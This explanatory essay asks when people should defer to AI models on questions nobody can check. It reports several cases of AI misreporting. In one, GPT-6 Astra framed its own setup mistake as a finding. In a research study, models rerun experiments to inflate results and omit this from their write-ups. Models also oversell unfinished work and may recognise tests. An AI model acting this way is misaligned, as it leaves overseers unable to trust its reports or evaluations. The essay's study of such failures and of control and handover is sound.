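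Some AI models show signs of recognizing when someone is testing them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that Mythos 5 shows awareness of being evaluated, or reasons about being graded, at rates the company describes as significant. This doesn't establish that the model would behave worse outside a test. But if it might, its good behaviour on a test it recognizes is weak evidence of how it would behave elsewhere, just as an advisor's honesty on small matters is weak evidence of honesty on large ones.

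Suppose a model passes 1,000 safety tests without a failure. If the tests are like ordinary use, its true failure rate is below about 0.3% at the 95% confidence level. If the model recognized 800 of the tests and might have behaved differently otherwise, only the other 200 count, and the upper limit rises to about 1.5%. If it recognized all of them, the passes set no upper limit on its failure rate in ordinary use. A failure would still be evidence of a problem, whether or not the model recognized the test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

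Testers also can't easily tell how many tests a model recognized. Apollo Research, which tests AI models, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5, according to the news site Forkast. Apollo cautioned that the newer model may recognize fewer tests, or may only mention it less often when it does.

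## When to defer to AI on questions nobody can check

An AI model's track record matters little when a person or a program can check the answer itself. The clearest case is a formal proof. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, which Alpöge had found with the company's model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and Lean's community certified it as correct the next day. Readers still have to trust the checking program, and someone has to confirm that the formal statement matches the hypothesis as mathematicians understand it. But nobody had to ask whether Claude's success on easier problems would carry over to this one.

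### Forecasts

Forecasts take longer to check, but they eventually get a score. The forecasting site Metaculus compares AI programs, or bots, with professional forecasters. On questions from summer 2026, a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time, so this was in effect a tie.

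Individual professionals still held the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten the season before. The choice of bots also mattered a lot, since a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in a separate contest, the Metaculus Cup, a bot led on August 20 and bots held five of the top ten places. Bots finished first and second when the contest ended in September. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

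The bots trailed the professionals by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 but by only 1.25 points in spring 2026. Someone who relied on the 2025 results a year later would have badly underrated the bots, even though the kind of question hadn't changed.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, replies in *Not So Fast* that Metaculus questions are short-term, which limits what anyone can conclude from them. It adds that no language model has matched its superforecasters in its work for clients, though it admits the sample is small. The company has a commercial interest in saying this, but it is right that the questions are short-term. Typical questions in the spring round were how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public by a certain date. The bots' record therefore has the same limits as the superforecasters' for a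 decision about the 2040s.

### Work that is hard to score

Many decisions are never scored. If a government adopts a strategy for a new technology, nobody finds out how the other strategies would have turned out. But researchers can test whether AI models that succeed at proofs and forecasts also succeed at open-ended work that experts can judge.

The research group Epoch AI tested AI models on its own staff's tasks, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models met 65% of the requirements that a human employee would have to meet. They did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on those that needed judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the length of the tested models' output too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It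 then presented these failures as a key finding about the models rather than as a mistake in the setup.

Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models in November. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 17 points less than Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Someone choosing between them by benchmarks would therefore have had no reason to prefer Claude Fable 5.2, which did much better work. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a reason not to let them grade the work.

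These results probably somewhat understate the models' abilities. Epoch had removed a chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first attempt, so the average over the remaining tasks leaves out that success. A model that meets most of the requirements can also be very useful, but only to someone who can spot the ones it missed.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether AI models could do original research. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and neither model had seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing on specialized chips. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gains after Owen and Bye adjusted for its slowness, and Fable 5's achieved none.

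A reader with only the write-ups would have concluded that the two AI models had made a discovery. In fact, the models had rerun nearly identical experiments so that random variation would eventually produce a good score, and their recorded reasoning showed that they recognized this would inflate the results. Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out. Owen and Bye found the problem because they checked every result by hand.

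Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, describes similar behavior in everyday use. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, he writes that models oversell their work, play down problems and stop early while claiming to have finished, mostly on large tasks that are hard to check. Having a second AI model review the work helps, but reviewers sometimes missed cheating even when their instructions described the exact kind to look for.

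He suspects that training is the cause. When graders can't easily tell good work from work that looks good, training rewards both. This could matter a lot for a strategy memo, though not for a proof, since a proof that passes the checker is correct. The gap between appearance and quality would be widest where the person choosing is least able to see it. If he is right, an AI's record on checkable tasks systematically overstates its quality on uncheckable ones because of how it was trained, and not just because the subject is unfamiliar.

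This is one researcher's experience, mostly with two older models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, on unusually demanding tasks. Greenblatt estimated about a 70% chance that this particular behavior would be greatly reduced within a year. But he thought something similar would very likely persist on tasks where experts often disagree and checking is nearly as hard as doing the work. Owen and Bye's results, from later models, suggest that at least some of the behavior has persisted.

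### Greenblatt's case for handing over

Despite this, Greenblatt thinks people may have to rely on AI for questions nobody can check. In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, deferring means letting AI models do virtually all the work of building their successors, managing the risks from other AI projects and making strategic decisions.

He gives two reasons why this may become hard to avoid. As AI models get faster and more capable, a project that waits for people to understand and approve each decision will fall behind one that doesn't. He also expects the alternative to trust, control, to stop working once models are capable enough. Control means safeguards that would keep people safe even if the AI were hostile. He regards a rushed handover as hugely risky and would much prefer more time, but if there is none, he thinks full deference is probably the best option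 left.

The AI models would need to have no hidden aim of gaining power and to pursue people's interests even when nobody can check their work. They would also need skills that companies may not prioritize, such as anticipating safety problems, reasoning about confusing concepts and making good decisions without feedback. Greenblatt suggests, as a rough target, that they match the judgment of top human experts over the equivalent of years of work.

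He would hand over to the weakest models that meet this standard. Weaker models are easier to supervise and less likely to be deceiving their developers. Choosing stronger models for their speed would save little time overall, because people would need months to prepare a safe handover whether the models then worked 20 or 500 times as fast as people.

The plan doesn't require the first models to be perfect, because they will be used partly to make the next ones more trustworthy. Greenblatt calls the range of starting points from which this works the "Basin of Good Deference". Suppose there are ten handovers, from people to the first models and then from each generation to the next, and the first has a 5% chance of going badly. If the risk stays the same each time, the chance that all ten go well is about 60%. If each generation halves the risk of the next handover, that chance rises to about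 90%. But if each generation makes the next handover 1.5 times as risky, at least one of the ten is certain to fail.

So much depends on whether the risk rises or falls, and there is no record of any such series. Greenblatt is fairly confident that something like the basin exists. He guesses that with a good start and about a month's lead over rivals, the models would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks. He also notes that the models may be unable to measure their own trustworthiness, and so may not know how much effort to spend on improving it. A model with slightly bad judgment would use that judgment to evaluate its successor.

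### Testing an AI for work nobody can check

Several of Greenblatt's proposed tests are held-out tests on a large scale. One removes the results of a well-understood field, such as string theory, from a model's training data and measures how far the model gets when it starts from an early state of the field. Another uses research that organizations have done but never published. The model can't have memorized it, and the people who did the work can judge whether the model reaches similar or better conclusions.

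Another test is to vary how well people supervise the training. Developers would train some models on short tasks with deliberately weak supervision, then measure how they do on longer, harder tasks that experts can still check. If the results barely depend on the quality of supervision, there is some reason to expect good work on tasks nobody can supervise, while a steady decline as supervision weakens would be a reason for caution about that work.

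Judging the models' work is a bigger obstacle than its duration. Suppose the models would work for five months after the handover, at 50 times human speed. A one-month trial would cover about four years of human work, so developers would only have to extrapolate by a factor of five. But if the project consists of conceptual arguments that take a lot of background to follow, experts might need many months or even years to check the trial's results.

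The approach assumes that developers have separately ruled out models that deceive their testers or act differently when they recognize a test. It also assumes that ordinary changes in circumstances are unlikely, on their own, to make good tests highly misleading. This second assumption is open to doubt. The AI weather model trained without strong storms forecast moderate storms when strong ones were coming, even though no deception was involved and the model looked normal on every ordinary measure. Greenblatt's tests are much broader than those measures, which should help, but a handover would also differ from the tests in more ways than a Category 5 storm differs from a Category 2. He doesn't expect the tests to provide a high level of assurance, and thinks doing them in a few months would be "a huge mess".

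### Objections and partial deference

A common objection to deferring to AI is that experts on AI safety disagree so much that nobody knows what good judgment on these questions looks like. Greenblatt replies that human researchers doing the same work would have the same problem, so the disagreement doesn't count against AI in particular. He adds that evidence would settle many of the disagreements, and that AI models could pursue several approaches in parallel or combine different ways of reasoning.

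The reply works against anyone who would leave the job to human researchers, but less well against those who would rather not do the job yet. Combining views may also be harder than it sounds, because experts who disagree about AI seldom act on an average of their colleagues' opinions. A model that learned judgment from them could easily learn the same habit.

AI may also develop the necessary skills too late. If good judgment without feedback requires learning from a few examples as efficiently as the best human experts do, a model with that ability could use far more data than any person and quickly become superhuman. It would then already be dangerous by the time anyone could safely defer to it. Greenblatt guesses that such efficient learning isn't necessary, but he isn't confident.

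To avoid the handover, governments could agree on a pause of several decades while people work on the problem, or researchers could try to build computer emulations of human minds. Greenblatt considers both harder to achieve. A more modest option is partial deference, in which people rely on AI for some tasks and keep others. For example, models could run experiments and write software while people decide the overall strategy, with safeguards in case a model misbehaves.

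Partial deference fits the evidence from Epoch better than a full handover, since models are strongest on well-defined tasks. It also lets people see how deference goes on small matters before extending it. Its weakness is that people would be slow at the tasks they kept, and the pressure to hand those over too would grow as the rest of the work sped up. Greenblatt sees it as a stage on the way to full deference, for roughly that reason. Someone who thinks competition can be slowed down has more reason to stay with partial deference.

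### Delegating to an agent with different aims

Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2026) give a mathematical reason for deferring to AI selectively in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*. They ask when a person should let an AI agent decide, given uncertainty about its beliefs, its aims and its *reach* (the options open to it).

Suppose first that the agent has the same aims as the person. The person should be willing to delegate every possible decision only if they *totally trust* the agent. This means that for any quantity *X* and any number *t*,

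E[*X* | the agent expects *X* to be at least *t*] ≥ *t*.

Deferring to an agent requires that if a person learned the agent expects a quantity to be at least some amount, they would expect at least that amount too, whatever the quantity. If the agent may also have different aims, delegating everything to it requires something close to perfect alignment. A person who learned exactly what the agent believes and wants would have to agree with its preferences between any two actions. Herrmann and colleagues assume that both parties are ideally rational, and argue that real AI systems, with less orderly aims, only make the problem harder.

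Delegating one kind of decision is much less demanding. In an example from the paper, a box contains −5, 3 or 8 dollars with equal probability. Alice can open it and take the result, or leave it closed. If she always opens it, she makes $2.00 on average. Bob knows one amount that isn't in the box. If Bob shared her aims, he would leave the box closed only when the remaining amounts were −5 and 3, and she would make $2.33 on average.

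But Bob's own payoff is Alice's plus $4 half the time and Alice's minus $3 the other half, so he sometimes makes the wrong choice for her about whether to open a box. If she delegates to him, she makes $1.92 on average. His information is worth 33 cents to her, but his misalignment costs her 42 cents, so she should decide for herself. If his payoff differed from hers by only plus $2 or minus $1, she would make $2.17 by delegating, and she should do so even though his aims still differ from hers.

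Reach, meaning the options available to an agent, can outweigh both information and aims. In another example, Alice can choose from three boxes and makes $0.67 per box on average. Bob knows no more than she does, but he can choose from the same three boxes and two better ones, and he averages $1.90. Even if he kept a dollar each time, Alice would gain by delegating, because she would average $0.90. Herrmann and colleagues note that reach can also make things much worse if the additional options are bad. When an AI agent in a new situation has options that people never had, nobody has seen how it chooses among them.

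### A break-even calculation

A single decision shows how these considerations combine. Suppose a chooser faces a new kind of question and would be right 60% of the time alone. An AI model would be right 95% of the time if its record transfers and 40% of the time if it doesn't. If the chance of transfer is *t*, the model's expected accuracy is

0.95*t* + 0.40(1 − *t*) = 0.40 + 0.55*t*.

This exceeds 0.60 when *t* is above 0.20/0.55, or about 36%. Above that threshold, the chooser should defer even if the record probably won't transfer, because the gain if it does (35 points) is larger than the loss if it doesn't (20 points).

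If there is a 50% chance that the model's track record transfers to these questions, its expected accuracy is only 67.5%, so a person can defer to it while being less confident in its answers than its record suggests. Any serious doubt about transfer also rules out total trust, which would mean delegating every decision to the model, but many single decisions are still worth delegating.

The threshold holds only if all errors are equally harmful. But the model might recommend something irreversible, such as releasing a modified organism, when the chooser's own plan could be undone. If the model's error would be *k* times as harmful as the chooser's, deferring has the lower expected harm when *k*(0.60 − 0.55*t*) is less than 0.40.

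| Cost of the model's error relative to the chooser's | Chance of transfer needed |
|---|---|
| The same | 36% |
| 2 times | 73% |
| 3 times | 85% |
| 5 times | 95% |
| 8 times or more | Deferring never pays |

If the harm is eight times as great, even certainty that the model's track record carries over to the new situation doesn't justify deferring, because the model would still be wrong 5% of the time. But irreversible losses don't always favor relying on one's own judgment. If a new epidemic is spreading and waiting would also do permanent damage, both kinds of error are irreversible, and the threshold for deferring goes back to a 36% chance that the track record carries over.

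A small trial can change the decision. Suppose the chooser puts the chance of transfer at 20% and so would not defer. Each right answer on a question of the new kind multiplies the odds of transfer by 0.95/0.40, or about 2.4, and each wrong answer divides them by 12. Five right answers out of five raise the chance from 20% to 95%, while four out of five raise it only to 40%.

If the chooser runs this trial and defers only when the result justifies it, overall accuracy rises from 60% to about 65%. Knowing for certain whether the record transfers would raise it to 67%, so five questions provide most of the possible benefit.

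But a trial needs questions with known answers, which are missing here, so Greenblatt's tests would use substitutes, such as an old research problem in a different field. Suppose the chooser thinks the model's accuracy has a 60% chance of carrying over to the real question if it carries over to the substitute, and a 10% chance otherwise. Five right answers on the substitute then raise the chance that it carries over to the real question from 20% to about 57%. That is enough to defer when errors are equally harmful, but not when the model's error would be twice as harmful.

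### Do people rely less on AI in unfamiliar cases?

People may not rely less on an AI when it faces unfamiliar cases. In *You'd Better Stop!*, a randomized experiment from 2021, Chun-Wei Chiang and Ming Yin found that people relied on a model's recommendations more when the cases differed from its training data. Making them aware that the model might do worse on such cases reduced the over-reliance. Showing them how the data were distributed and how well the model performed didn't seem to help.

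Unfamiliar cases are harder for people as well as for the model, and someone whose accuracy falls further than the model's should defer to it more. But people have to be told how uncertain the model is, while they feel their own uncertainty directly.

In 2021, Han Liu, Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan compared familiar and unfamiliar cases in three prediction tasks. People assisted by a model came closer to matching the model's accuracy on unfamiliar cases than on familiar ones. People found the model more useful with interactive explanations, but these did little to improve their accuracy and may have reinforced their biases.

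The models in these experiments were simple programs that made narrow predictions. A current language model can also write a fluent defence of its answer. Greenblatt says that when he uses such models on hard-to-check work, they seem to make good progress, but he later finds that the work has gone much less well. He is an expert who was looking for problems, so a layperson would probably take longer to notice them.

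### Human judgment has no record either

The chooser's assumed accuracy of 60% needs the same scrutiny as the AI's 95%. Human experts have no scores on unprecedented questions, and the superforecasters' low probabilities for recent AI progress show that an excellent human record can fail to transfer. If the chooser's accuracy on the new question is 50%, the chance that the AI's record transfers needs to be only 18%, rather than 36%, to justify deferring. If the chooser's accuracy is 40% or less, the AI is at least as accurate whether or not its record transfers.

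AI models can also be tested in ways that human experts can't. Developers can train a model only on texts from before a war and ask it to forecast the outcome, whereas a historian can't forget how the war ended. They can also give copies of a model different information and compare their answers. Greenblatt suggests using such experiments to find out which ways of reasoning would have worked best in past situations. An AI model could therefore acquire something close to a track record, which no living expert has, on questions that were unprecedented at the time.

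Human advisors have different advantages. People have long experience with how human competence and honesty vary, and with the signs that a colleague lacks the knowledge a question requires. They have little such experience with AI models, whose strengths and weaknesses differ from people's and change with every release. One expert's mistake also usually doesn't spread to other experts, whereas thousands of copies of one model would share its errors and could act on them before anyone noticed.

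The lack of a human record matters less when the model's errors would do more harm. If the model's and the chooser's errors are equally harmful, lowering the chooser's accuracy from 60% to 50% halves the chance of transfer needed to justify deferring. If the model's error would be five times as harmful, the same change lowers the required chance only from 95% to 91%. Doubts about human judgment therefore strongly support deferring on decisions that people can reverse, but only weakly support it on irreversible ones.
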